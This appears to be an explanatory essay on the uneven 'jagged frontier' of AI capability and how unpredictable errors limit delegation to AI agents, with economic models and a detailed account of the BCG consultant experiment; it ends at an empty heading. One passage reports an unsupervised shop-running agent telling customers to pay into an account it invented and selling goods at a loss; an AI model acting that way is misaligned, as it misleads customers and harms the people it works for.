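# The jagged frontier of AI capability and unpredictable failure as a barrier to delegation

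## What the jagged frontier is and why it bears on delegation

The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks an AI system does well and tasks it does badly. The boundary is jagged because it does not follow what people find easy or hard. For example, a model that writes working software may miscount the mugs in a photograph. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a database. Anyone who delegates to an agent has to decide beforehand which tasks to give it.

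*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models, the most capable then available, on checking cases against written rules. One set of rules, about English language, offered several ways to meet a requirement, and every model tested on it got all 43 cases right. The models failed on chains of exceptions, where one exception modifies another. They tended to answer no when the correct answer under the rules was yes, and they most often missed the case of a 59-year-old veteran. An office clerk might find the exceptions harder to apply but would still see them as part of the same job.

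Newer models make mistakes on much easier material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question came with three close variants that keep the same logic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best. It answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. When it had to answer every question four times, it got every answer right in only 92.4% of the four-question families. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already missed, so these rates do not measure how often Astra fails in ordinary use. They do show that a correct answer to one question does not guarantee a correct answer to a close variant, or even to the same question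 asked again.

### Where the idea came from

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Ethan Mollick and colleagues introduced the phrase in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which they posted in September 2023. It describes what they found in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, where help from AI improved the consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on another that looked no harder. In a blog post quoted by the broadcasters' trade site NAB Amplify, Mollick pictured the AI's capability as an invisible wall around a centre, with harder tasks lying further out. A sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words seem equally far from the centre, but at the time they fell on different sides of the wall.

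Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. His example was a leading model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) records in *Phrase*, a note on the term's history, that Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it before. The point in Karpathy's post that matters most for delegation is that some things work extremely well and some fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted in The Irish Times, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, 2026).

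The two phrases have slightly different meanings. Karpathy was describing what a model can do by itself. The published version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* defines the frontier by how the model affects the work of a person using it. A task is inside the frontier if AI help improves the result and outside if AI help makes it worse. A task's position therefore depends partly on the person, because a mediocre answer does no harm to someone who sees that it is mediocre.

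The observation is much older than either phrase. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning was easy for machines and basic perception was hard. They also argue that jaggedness is relative to people. Humans have uneven skills too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human population would count as smooth.

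That idea gives them a way to put a number on it. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all the tasks, after capping extreme values, for instance at 3 in either direction. It is zero for a model that beats or trails people by the same margin on every task. In a worked example with two tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stood 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, stood 2.29 and 0.47 above the same baselines, for an index of 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration.

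Still, the arithmetic helps distinguish jaggedness, a property of the model's scores, from unpredictability, which depends on what the user knows. A model is unpredictable to a user who cannot tell, before relying on an output, whether it will be right. Someone with a complete and accurate profile of a very jagged model could predict where it would fail.

Nobody has such a profile, and the frontier keeps moving. Mollick observed in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that by late 2025 models had become good at very hard mathematics, once a famous weakness, but still failed at fairly simple visual puzzles. A year later, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that the gaps in Anthropic's newest model no longer consisted of simple errors or invented facts, "which makes it harder to describe." That is one experienced user's impression, but if it is right, the remaining gaps may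 be no easier to find even though there are fewer of them. It takes an expert to find a weak judgement in a long and otherwise expert report, whereas anyone can count the words in a 50-word poem.

### Delegation and assistance

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as dividing up a job and also transferring authority and responsibility, with somebody remaining accountable for the outcome. For AI agents, the practical difference between assistance and delegation is how much a person checks the output before it takes effect. The same email from the same model counts as assistance if someone reads it before it is sent, and as delegation if it is sent with little or no checking.

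Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a case in which an AI agent's mistakes lost money because nobody reviewed its work. Anthropic let an earlier model run a small shop for its employees. The agent sometimes told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and when employees asked for tungsten cubes, it set prices without checking what the metal cost and sold them at a loss. A shopkeeper reading its drafts would have caught both mistakes in seconds.

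However, the verification cost (the time or money needed to check an output well enough to catch its errors) varies enormously from task to task. If checking takes as long as doing the work, delegating it saves no time. Tomašev and colleagues note that formal proofs and formally verified code require hardly any trust in the delegate because a machine can check them, while open-ended research requires either a very trustworthy delegate or expensive oversight. They also distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it or deleting a database. Review can also fail, as it did when the Boston consultants had every chance to correct the AI's output and still relied on it too much.

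People can delegate to one another without checking everything partly because they infer one skill from another. If an accountant can consolidate the books of six subsidiaries, a manager can safely assume that the accountant can handle an expense claim. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. A manager who makes the same inferences about an AI agent will trust it with tasks it gets wrong, and may also withhold work it could do.

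### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Complaints that AI is unpredictable run together three different problems, which have different remedies.

One is that the user does not know which kinds of task will fail. The rule-checking failures are an example. Another is a 2025 result described in The Yale Review. Researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were a bit smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives some reasons why users in 2023 started without this knowledge. The models had abilities that nobody had deliberately built in, those abilities were growing quickly, and developers offered no guidance on how best to use the systems, so people learned by trial and error and swapped tips on forums. Developers may not have known much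 about where the models would fail either. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) could explain only part of the failures of a network trained on a small artificial task whose structure the researchers knew completely. In a large system, they would rarely know even which intermediate steps a task requires.

Failures of this kind are systematic, so a user can learn them. In 2024 Mollick advised keeping an "impossibility list" of things AI almost manages and trying them again with each new model, advice that the programmer Willison (2024) reposted. But what a user learns about one model transfers poorly to others and can go out of date. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models visual tasks that people solve 96% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and the models' successes overlapped only weakly. When *Confidently Wrong* repeated some of its tests six weeks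 later with the same prompts, several results no longer held, although no developer had announced a new version.

Inconsistency is a separate problem, in which an agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails at the same task on the next. Knowing which tasks the agent usually does well doesn't help a user predict which runs will fail, because nothing about the task distinguishes a good run from a bad one. Suppose two agents each get 90% of their work right across ten equally common kinds of office task. The first always fails at reconciling invoices and never at anything else, while the second fails one time in ten at every kind of task. A user who knows the first agent's pattern can keep the invoices and delegate the other nine kinds of work without any errors, but a user of the second can learn only how often it fails. Running a task several times and comparing the answers will expose some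 inconsistent errors, but it multiplies the cost and helps little when an action takes effect on the first run.

Finally, a wrong answer may carry no warning sign, because language models produce fluent, plausible errors. The Yale Review notes that they will summarise a book that does not exist as confidently as one that does. A second model may not catch such errors either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six frontier models as judges of long agent runs and found that none detected failure cleanly. Some flagged runs that were fine, and others missed real failures. GPT-5.5 identified the step where a software task went wrong 21.9% of the time, or 48.7% when answers within three steps were counted as correct. Stronger models have come out since then, so these figures may understate what a judge can do now.

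Of the three problems, the lack of warning probably matters most for delegation, because fixing it would make the other two much less serious. If an agent reliably flagged its doubtful outputs, a user could delegate every task and check only the flagged items. The user would then care very little whether the errors came from a blind spot or from chance.

### The claim and its rival

The claim to be tested is that unpredictability, more than the average error rate, stops users from knowing when they can trust an agent. The reasoning is that a user with one task to delegate needs to know the local reliability, the chance that the agent gets that task right, rather than an average over many tasks. Local reliability can be low even when the average is good, as economic models of the problem make explicit. Kelly and colleagues make the related argument that, for many automated workflows and for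 critical or time-sensitive tasks, people can use a model only if they are highly confident that it will complete the task without failures.

The rival view is that users hold back simply because agents still fail too often. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on the group's everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards the group applies to human work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of the six met the standard for an employee. An employer with standards like Epoch's would gain little from knowing exactly which tasks agents can do, since it would still have to avoid delegating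 most of its work. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, rates current models far more highly and holds that they can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". But a person has to provide that guidance, and work that needs much of it is closer to assistance than to delegation.

The two explanations overlap, because an agent that never failed would have no failures to predict. But a high error rate can deter delegation even when the failures are predictable, as the rival view holds. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, all six models failed each of five puzzles that involved counting tangled loops. People who have seen those results can predict that the models will fail at this task, and would decline to delegate it for that reason.

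The most direct way to test whether unpredictable errors or the overall error rate limits delegation is to hold accuracy fixed and vary how predictable the errors are. If people delegate more to the agent whose mistakes fall in known places, that supports the unpredictability explanation, whereas the error rate is the better explanation if only overall accuracy changes how much they delegate. Evidence that people are good at guessing which tasks an AI will get wrong would also count against unpredictability, even if models perform erratically on benchmarks. Accuracy has been rising quickly, so changes in delegation over time offer another test. If delegation rises with accuracy while agents remain inconsistent and their errors remain hard to spot, then the error rate was the constraint.

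Records of what people delegate are harder to interpret. If unpredictability is the obstacle, people should delegate mostly where results are easy to check or mistakes are easy to undo, as in much of programming. But the rival view predicts the same pattern, because developers can train models most readily on tasks whose results a machine can check, and these may well be the tasks with the lowest error rates. Evidence that people do not hold back from delegating would count against both explanations. Users who cannot see where an agent fails may delegate too much, in which case unpredictability would cause harm after they had handed over the work.

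## Economic models of when unpredictable errors outweigh the error rate

Whether delegating work to an agent is worthwhile depends on its error rate, how much damage its failures do, and whether anyone can predict them. Economists have built several models of how these factors trade off, and an example with two agents can show the basic logic.

Suppose a right result is worth 1, an uncaught error is worth −L, and a task the human does as before is worth 0. Agent A gets 90% of its tasks right, but nobody can tell in advance which 10% it will get wrong. Agent B gets only 80% right, but its user knows exactly which tasks it will get wrong and keeps those. Delegating everything to A is worth 0.9 − 0.1L per task on average. Using B is worth 0.8 per task on average, whatever L is, because its user never acts on its errors.

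Agent A is the better choice when the loss from an error, L, is less than 1. The two agents are equally good at L = 1, and B is better when L is higher. At L = 2, A is worth 0.7. At L = 15 it is worth −0.6, so a sensible user would not delegate to it, even though it is right nine times out of ten.

How accurate would A have to be to match B? Call its accuracy a and set the two values equal:

a − (1 − a)L = 0.8, so a = (0.8 + L) / (1 + L)

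To be as useful as an agent that fails at one task in five, A must succeed at 93.3% of tasks when L = 2 and 98.75% when L = 15. In the high-stakes case, where L = 15, A can therefore make at most one error in 80 tasks.

A lower accuracy, L / (1 + L), is enough to make A better than nothing. That is 66.7% at L = 2 and 93.75% at L = 15. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes grading AI models with the same payoffs. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, or 15 points when t is 93.75%. A model scores best by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above t. A model like A that could do this would become more like B, but only if its confidence were higher on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong.

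Even a fairly crude warning recovers most of what B offers. Suppose it flags 15 of every 100 tasks given to A, including 8 of the 10 that A would fail and 7 that A would get right. The user keeps the flagged tasks and delegates the other 85, of which A gets 83 right and 2 wrong. A is now worth 0.83 − 0.02L, which is 0.79 at L = 2 and 0.53 at L = 15.

A and B differ in both accuracy and predictability, so a cleaner comparison keeps A's accuracy at 90% and changes only what the user knows. If the user could foresee A's failures, A would be worth 0.9. Without that foresight, A falls short of a perfect agent by 0.1 because there are tasks it cannot do, and by a further 0.1L because the user does not know which tasks they are. At L = 2, the lack of foresight reduces A's value by twice as much as the lack of ability. But halving A's error rate would halve both losses, which is one reason the two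 explanations for people's reluctance to delegate are hard to separate.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, tried to build this trade-off into an AI system. They trained classifiers, which sort cases into categories, to be as useful as possible to a person who accepts confident predictions and works out the doubtful cases alone. In their main set-up, an error lost 1 point. The person was always right but lost 0.5 points for the effort of working out a case, so they did best to accept any prediction with a confidence of at least 75%. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier trained this way was right about 69% of the time instead of 86%, but the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.65.

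On all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital, giving up accuracy for predictability lowered the payoff that the person and classifier actually earned. The payoff calculated from the classifier's own confidence mostly went up, but that confidence was not a good enough guide to when the classifier was right. The trade can help, but only if the classifier's errors are predicted correctly.

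### What checking changes

The comparison so far assumes that nobody checks A's work before using it. If the user can check each output at a cost c and catch every error, A is worth 0.9 − c, because the failed tasks go back to the human. A then beats B whenever c is below 0.1, however high the stakes.

A's user can accept its unpredictable errors, at a cost of 0.1L, pay c for checks, or give up A and lose the 0.9 it would be worth if the user could foresee its errors. The cost of unpredictability is the smallest of these three amounts, so it is large only when uncaught errors and checks are both expensive.

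*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, gives a rough idea of how large c can be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a draft. If a right result saves the expert's whole time, c is 109/404, or about 0.27. Checking everything is then a poor substitute for foresight, because even an agent that never failed would be worth only 0.73, less than B, to a user who reviewed all its work.

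*GDPval*'s own estimate of time saved has the same form. It adds up the model's working time, the review time and, when the draft isn't good enough, the expert's time to redo the task. Graders preferred the drafts of GPT-5, a 2025 model, to the expert's own work 39% of the time. Using its drafts and checking them therefore saves about 0.39 − 0.27 = 0.12 of the expert's time, or slightly less after counting the few minutes the model takes, and the work goes 1.12 times as fast. Newer models would save more, but *Counting the Bandages* points out that if every output is reviewed, the work cannot go more than about 3.7 times as fast, however good the model, unless reviewing gets faster. The 109-minute review time comes from the graders, so an ordinary reviewer might be quicker. A nearly right draft may also need only ten minutes of fixing, whereas the calculation assumes the expert starts over.

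The cost of checking varies widely between kinds of work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, tie it to how long an error takes to appear. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, whereas a bad venture capital investment may take years to become apparent, and whoever approved it remains responsible for it throughout. In their formula, the cost is the checker's wage multiplied by this delay and divided by the checker's experience. Experience speeds up checking but also raises the wage, so hiring an expert doesn't always make checking cheaper. They argue that people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check the results in seconds. That fits the two-agent example and the rival view, that the error rate is the barrier, equally well.

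Real checks also miss errors. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, and each extra bit of checking effort catches fewer errors than the last. In this model the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in the worker's ability can change which is best. With the paper's default numbers, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success raises the worker's utility by 8 and failure lowers it by 6. If doing the task by hand lowers utility by 1, the worker should do everything by hand when their checking ability is just below 0.35 on the paper's scale and delegate everything when it is just above, even though their checks will then catch only about a third of the AI's errors.

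A worker who finds the task more tiring, at a cost of 2, and is bad at checking does best by delegating everything and checking nothing, because the saved effort makes up for the AI's lower accuracy. The employer, which loses more from failures and gains less from the saved effort, is worse off than before the AI arrived. Catalini and colleagues expect something similar on a larger scale, with firms using AI agents even where checking costs too much, because it is in their private interest. In both accounts, unpredictable errors do damage rather than hold back delegation, because whoever decides to delegate bears only part of the loss.

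### Gans's model of a jagged tool

The two-agent example takes the pattern of errors as given. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, derives the pattern from gaps in what an AI knows. Imagine every task laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. At certain points the AI knows the right answer. These knowledge points lie at random along the line with an average density λ (lambda), and between them the AI has to guess from the nearest point on each side. The right answers wander erratically from one task to the next (formally, they follow Brownian motion, a continuous random walk), so the guess gets less reliable as the distance from the known points grows. In a gap of length X, at a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

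σ² = d(X − d) / X

It is zero at both ends of the gap, reaches X/4 in the middle and averages X/6. The AI therefore does badly in long gaps.

Users also run into long gaps more often than they might expect. Gans explains this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a walker covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe.

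When the knowledge points lie at random, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. Dividing this larger gap by 6 gives an expected error of 1/(3λ), twice the error calculated from the average gap.

Next comes the decision to use the AI. In the model, using it on a task is worth 1 − σ²/q and not using it is worth 0. The number q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch and low when the stakes are high. A blind user, one who can't see the error at the particular task, has to accept or refuse the AI for everything at once. This user should accept only if the tolerance is at least as large as the expected error, which means

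R = 3λq ≥ 1

R is the tolerance divided by the average error, and blind use is worth 1 − 1/R. The same agent can have a high R for drafting emails and a low R for making payments.

The blind user's choice depends only on an average over the tasks this user meets. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a model of how people's skills change as they delegate, treats jaggedness in much the same way. The AI's skill varies at random from task to task, but the only lasting change to the model is a higher expected loss. For instance, an AI with a skill of 1 on half of its tasks and 0.6 on the other half causes the same expected loss as one with a skill of about 0.72 on everything. Jaggedness that nobody can foresee therefore acts like a somewhat higher error rate. Foresight is valuable because it lets the user choose which tasks to delegate.

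### What it is worth to see the gaps

Suppose now that the user can see the expected error at each task before deciding. This informed user delegates only when σ² is no greater than q, like a walker who crosses the 2-metre spans and stays off the 8-metre ones. Gans works out the value of informed use as the value of blind use plus the losses that the user avoids:

U = 1 − 1/R + ∫₀¹ (1 + 6t(1 − t)/R) · exp(−R / (3t(1 − t))) dt

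Here t is the task's relative position in its gap, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. At R = 1, blind use is worth nothing, while informed use is worth about 0.34 of what a perfect tool would be worth. The formulas give these results for four values of R:

| R | Blind user delegates | Value to blind user | Informed user delegates | Value to informed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 35% | 0.18 |
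| 1 | 100% | 0 | 61% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.50 | 88% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.67 | 96% | 0.68 |

At R = 0.5, the blind user refuses to use a tool that would be useful for about a third of the tasks. This is the model's clearest case of unpredictability as a barrier to delegation. From R = 1 upwards, unpredictability instead increases delegation, because a blind user hands over some tasks that an informed user would hold back. Foresight still makes the tool more valuable in this range, but it does so by reducing how much the tool is used.

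The table also shows that human review is most useful for a tool that is almost good enough to use without it. Gans assumes that a check reveals the local error, so a user who checks gets the informed value minus the cost of the check. At R = 1, a check is worthwhile if it costs up to 0.34. At R = 2 the limit is 0.05, because blind use already works fairly well. At R = 0.5 it is 0.18, because the user can refuse the tool and lose nothing. A check costing 0.27, as in the professional tasks above, would be worthwhile at R = 1 but not at 0.5 or 2.

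A similar result holds for the slower reasoning modes that many AI systems offer, which use more computing time to get a better answer. In the model, reasoning caps the error in the worst gaps but adds a fixed cost per task. An informed user can use it only on the tasks that need it, while a blind user has to use it on every task or none.

### Why better models stay jagged, and why users learn slowly

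Gans models a more capable AI as having a higher density of knowledge points, which shrinks all the gaps in proportion. If the bridge gets twice as many pylons, its spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the long ones. The average span the walker experiences halves to 3.4 metres, which is still 1.36 times the engineer's average. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

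Although relative jaggedness stays the same, the errors that matter to a given user become rarer. Going from R = 0.5 to R = 3 cuts the share of tasks beyond the user's tolerance from 65% to 4%. Relative jaggedness also stays constant only if the new knowledge points land at random. A developer who aims them at the longest gaps gets far more out of each one, because the benefit of splitting a gap grows with the square of its length. If the same number of points were evenly spaced, the expected error would be half as large. Only measurement can show whether real models are becoming smoother.

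Users have to learn from experience where an AI is unreliable. In Gans's account, each time they check an output, they learn roughly how reliable the AI is on that task and on similar ones. A formula gives an upper limit on how much uncertainty can remain about the least familiar task after a given number of checks. The number of checks needed to lower this limit depends heavily on how many ways tasks can differ. In one standard model, where reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks, halving the limit takes about 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in one respect, 64 times as many if they differ in five, and about 2,000 times as many if they differ in ten. This may be why people quickly work out what an AI can do within a narrow routine but struggle to do so for open-ended work.

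The formula is closer to a minimum speed of learning, although Gans calls it a speed limit on mastery. A user who always tests the least familiar tasks will learn at least this fast, and the formula doesn't rule out learning faster. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that learning is slow. Slow learning is still plausible, because few users would test an AI so systematically, and doing so would be too risky where errors are dangerous.

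Cautious users may also stop learning what the AI can do. Suppose they delegate only the tasks they are confident it can do, and see results only for those tasks. If a new version is much better at a task they gave up on long ago, they won't give it that task, so they won't discover the improvement or benefit from it. Gans calls this the abstention trap. It arises even though Gans's model assumes that a new version is never worse at any task, so trying it on old tasks carries no extra risk.

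The trap is complete only if users learn nothing from anyone else and draw no conclusions about tasks unlike the ones they delegate. Real users read reviews and watch colleagues, and Mollick suggests a simple way out, which is to keep a list of tasks AI almost manages and retry them with every new model. Delegation can also spread when AI improves at tasks close to those users already delegate, because better results than expected on one task make similar tasks look safer. But if the trap holds even partly, delegation should lag behind accuracy, especially for tasks that people tried early and abandoned.

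### How much depends on the assumptions

Real tasks differ in many ways at once rather than along a single line. Gans shows that the inspection paradox still holds in more dimensions, where the gaps become regions and a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a large empty region than a small one. The exact doubling of the expected error and the figures in the table do not carry over, so the figures are best read as showing the shape of the relationship.

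Random coverage is a more serious simplification, because developers have an incentive to train their models on the tasks that customers bring most often. If the walker on the bridge spent 80% of the distance on the short spans, the average span underfoot would be 3.2 metres, and the engineer's 5 metres would be too high. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, states more generally that an organisation loses more than a benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it most often gives the AI are the ones the AI handles worst. This will be true of only some organisations, and each can find out whether it is one of them by auditing its own mix of tasks.

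The model's blind user can't see individual gaps but knows the average error over their own tasks, which is more than most people know about an AI agent. Such a user may delegate too little, but someone who doesn't know the average may delegate too much. Gans considers an organisation that relies instead on a benchmark with one question from each region, whatever the region's length. This makes the average error look half as large as it is, so whenever the true R is between 0.5 and 1, the organisation adopts a tool that its workers would be better off refusing. Even with the right figures, a worker who wants to save effort may delegate below the threshold. With an effort cost of 0.5, for example, the worker will delegate everything once R reaches two thirds.

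The model also leaves out inconsistency between runs, because each task has a fixed expected error. A user of an inconsistent agent could become informed only through a warning on each run or by checking.

### Better information or a better model

Predictability should matter most when stakes are high, so Gans extends the model to cover high stakes by penalizing large errors disproportionately. In this version, a jagged supplier with more knowledge points, placed at random, competes with a rival that has fewer points, spaced more evenly. If the jagged supplier has the lower average error but more extreme failures, users with low stakes prefer it and users with high enough stakes prefer its rival. This split gives only limited support to the claim that unpredictability matters more than the error rate. When the rival's points are perfectly even, the formulas produce the split only if the jagged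 supplier has between 2 and about 2.45 times as many points. Above that range, the jagged supplier has both a lower average error and less extreme failures, so everyone should choose it.

The main model gives a similar result on the choice between better information and higher accuracy. At R = 0.5, perfect foresight raises the tool's value from 0 to 0.18. To get as much from blind use, the developer would have to cut the average error by nearly 60%. Halving it would only bring the tool to the threshold, where blind use is still worth nothing. At R = 1, foresight is worth 0.34, but cutting the average error by about a third achieves the same, and halving it achieves more. At R = 2, foresight adds only 0.05.

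Below the threshold, information and accuracy are complements. Raising R from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.16 for an informed user but nothing for a blind one, who gets no value from the tool either way. Above the threshold, they are substitutes. Raising R from 2 to 3 adds 0.17 for the blind user but only about 0.12 for the informed one, who was already avoiding many of the errors that the improvement removes.

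The model therefore only partly supports the claim. Unpredictability is the bigger obstacle when an agent's average error is well above what the user can tolerate but the agent does a fair share of the work reliably. Once the average error is tolerable, the blind user delegates everything, and most of the remaining gain comes from reducing errors. Gans does not estimate R for any real job, so we need evidence on how people use today's agents to tell which case describes them.

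## The Boston Consulting Group experiment

The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name put skilled professionals in much the same position as Gans's blind user. They had an AI model that was good at some parts of their work and bad at others, and nobody had told them which. The version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* published in *Organization Science* in 2026 gives the final results. The consultants did the work in May and June 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April, which was the best model available at the time. Today's models are far stronger, so the size of the effects may be more out of date than the ways people came to rely on the model.

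### How the experiment worked

The 758 participants made up about 7% of the individual-contributor consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They were early in their careers, and roughly half had been at the firm for a year or less. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to a series of product-launch tasks and the other 373 to a business case.

Everyone first did a similar task without AI to measure their baseline ability. The researchers then randomly split each arm into three groups. One continued without AI, one got GPT-4 through a chat tool that logged every exchange, and one got the same tool plus a prompt engineering overview, which consisted of videos and documents on how to use the model effectively.

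The consultants had reasons to try hard. Honest effort earned them recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, the worst 5% of performers lost that recognition, and the firm told supervisors about the top 20%. BCG's appraisals reward good work delivered by the deadline, regardless of hours spent, so the consultants had little to gain from rushing.

Senior BCG staff who had once done the participants' job designed the tasks. The team then tested them on GPT-4 and adjusted them several times, until one set suited the model and the other did not. These are the average results for each group:

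| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality of launch answers (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Minutes to reach the last launch task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Correct answers to the business case | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent on the business case | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the business-case memo (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

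### Launching a shoe

In the first arm, consultants had 90 minutes to plan a new shoe for a neglected market. The 18 tasks began with listing at least ten ideas and included naming the product, segmenting the market and writing a press release. The last task, an outline for a 2,500-word article, was long enough to keep everyone busy until time ran out.

Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks on average and reached the last one 25.1% faster. Their answers scored about 30% higher with GPT-4 alone and 34% higher with the overview as well. (The 2023 working paper put the improvement at more than 40%, and that older figure still circulates.)

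Business students graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. The grading was subjective, and some students were much harsher than others, so the researchers had footwear-design specialists grade all 18 tasks again. The specialists found slightly larger gains, of 36% and 39%. But when design graders scored the shoe ideas one at a time and only for creativity, the gains were 12% and 14%. GPT-4 may have helped people develop and present ideas more than it helped them think of good ones.

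Among consultants with AI, those who scored in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). This gap probably overstates how much more AI helped the weaker performers, because it compares people's scores on the main task with their own baseline scores. Some people land in the bottom half through bad luck and would do better next time without help. Luck seems to have played a large part here, since each extra point on the baseline task was associated with only 0.17 of a point more on the main task.

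*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer et al., 2023), BCG's own report on the experiment, warns that when GPT-4 is good at a task, people's attempts to improve its output can backfire. Human review can therefore lower the quality of the work as well as take up the reviewer's time, a risk left out of the simple two-agent calculations. Someone who doesn't know which side of the frontier a task is on can go wrong by rewriting a good draft as well as by trusting a bad one.

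### The brand case

Consultants in the second arm received a case about Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. The chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders.

The spreadsheet looked complete but was misleading without the interviews, which contained subtle details that changed what the figures meant. BCG had adapted the kind of case it uses in job interviews so that its consultants would do well and GPT-4 would struggle. GPT-4 had the instructions, the data and the interviews. It handled the numbers correctly at face value, but it missed the crucial point in the interviews and recommended the wrong brand.

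Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4 the figure was 70.6%, and with GPT-4 and the overview it was 60%.

The share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower among AI users, as the body of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* makes clear. The abstract describes them as "19% less likely" to give a correct answer, which many readers will take to mean a relative fall of 19%. About 65% of the two AI groups combined answered correctly, a relative fall of 23%. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

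Still, most of the consultants with AI got the case right, even though a straightforward prompt would have given them the wrong answer. They must have ignored the model, corrected it or guided it to a better analysis. Assuming that AI helped nobody who would have failed alone, a little under a quarter of those who would have succeeded alone got the case wrong because they used it.

One possible explanation for the 19-point gap is that the consultants using GPT-4 didn't know where it fails. They were free not to rely on it, and a consultant who knew it would get this case wrong could have closed the chat window and done as well as the group without AI.

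But some consultants may have suspected that the answer needed more work and submitted it anyway to save effort, as the worker does in the model by Huang and colleagues. The times are consistent with this. Consultants could leave as soon as they finished, and those with AI used only about half of their hour. Compared with the group that had no AI, consultants with GPT-4 alone finished nearly 7 minutes sooner on average, and those who also had the overview finished about 11 and a half minutes sooner. Dividing the time saved by the extra errors gives 49 minutes saved per additional wrong recommendation with GPT-4 alone and 47 with the overview. A real client deciding where to invest would be badly served by that trade. A consultant advising a fictional client may have found it more tempting, although the bonus scheme was meant to discourage it.

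The overview's effect is harder to explain as laziness. The overview taught people to use GPT-4 effectively and raised quality a little further on the shoe tasks. On the brand case, the group that received it was about 11 percentage points less accurate than the group with GPT-4 alone. That difference could be chance (p = 0.08), but the overview group also finished significantly faster. One plausible explanation is that the overview made people more confident in the model without making them better at spotting its mistakes. If so, general training in AI could increase people's reliance on it faster than it improves their judgement about when to rely on it.

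### Wrong answers that read well

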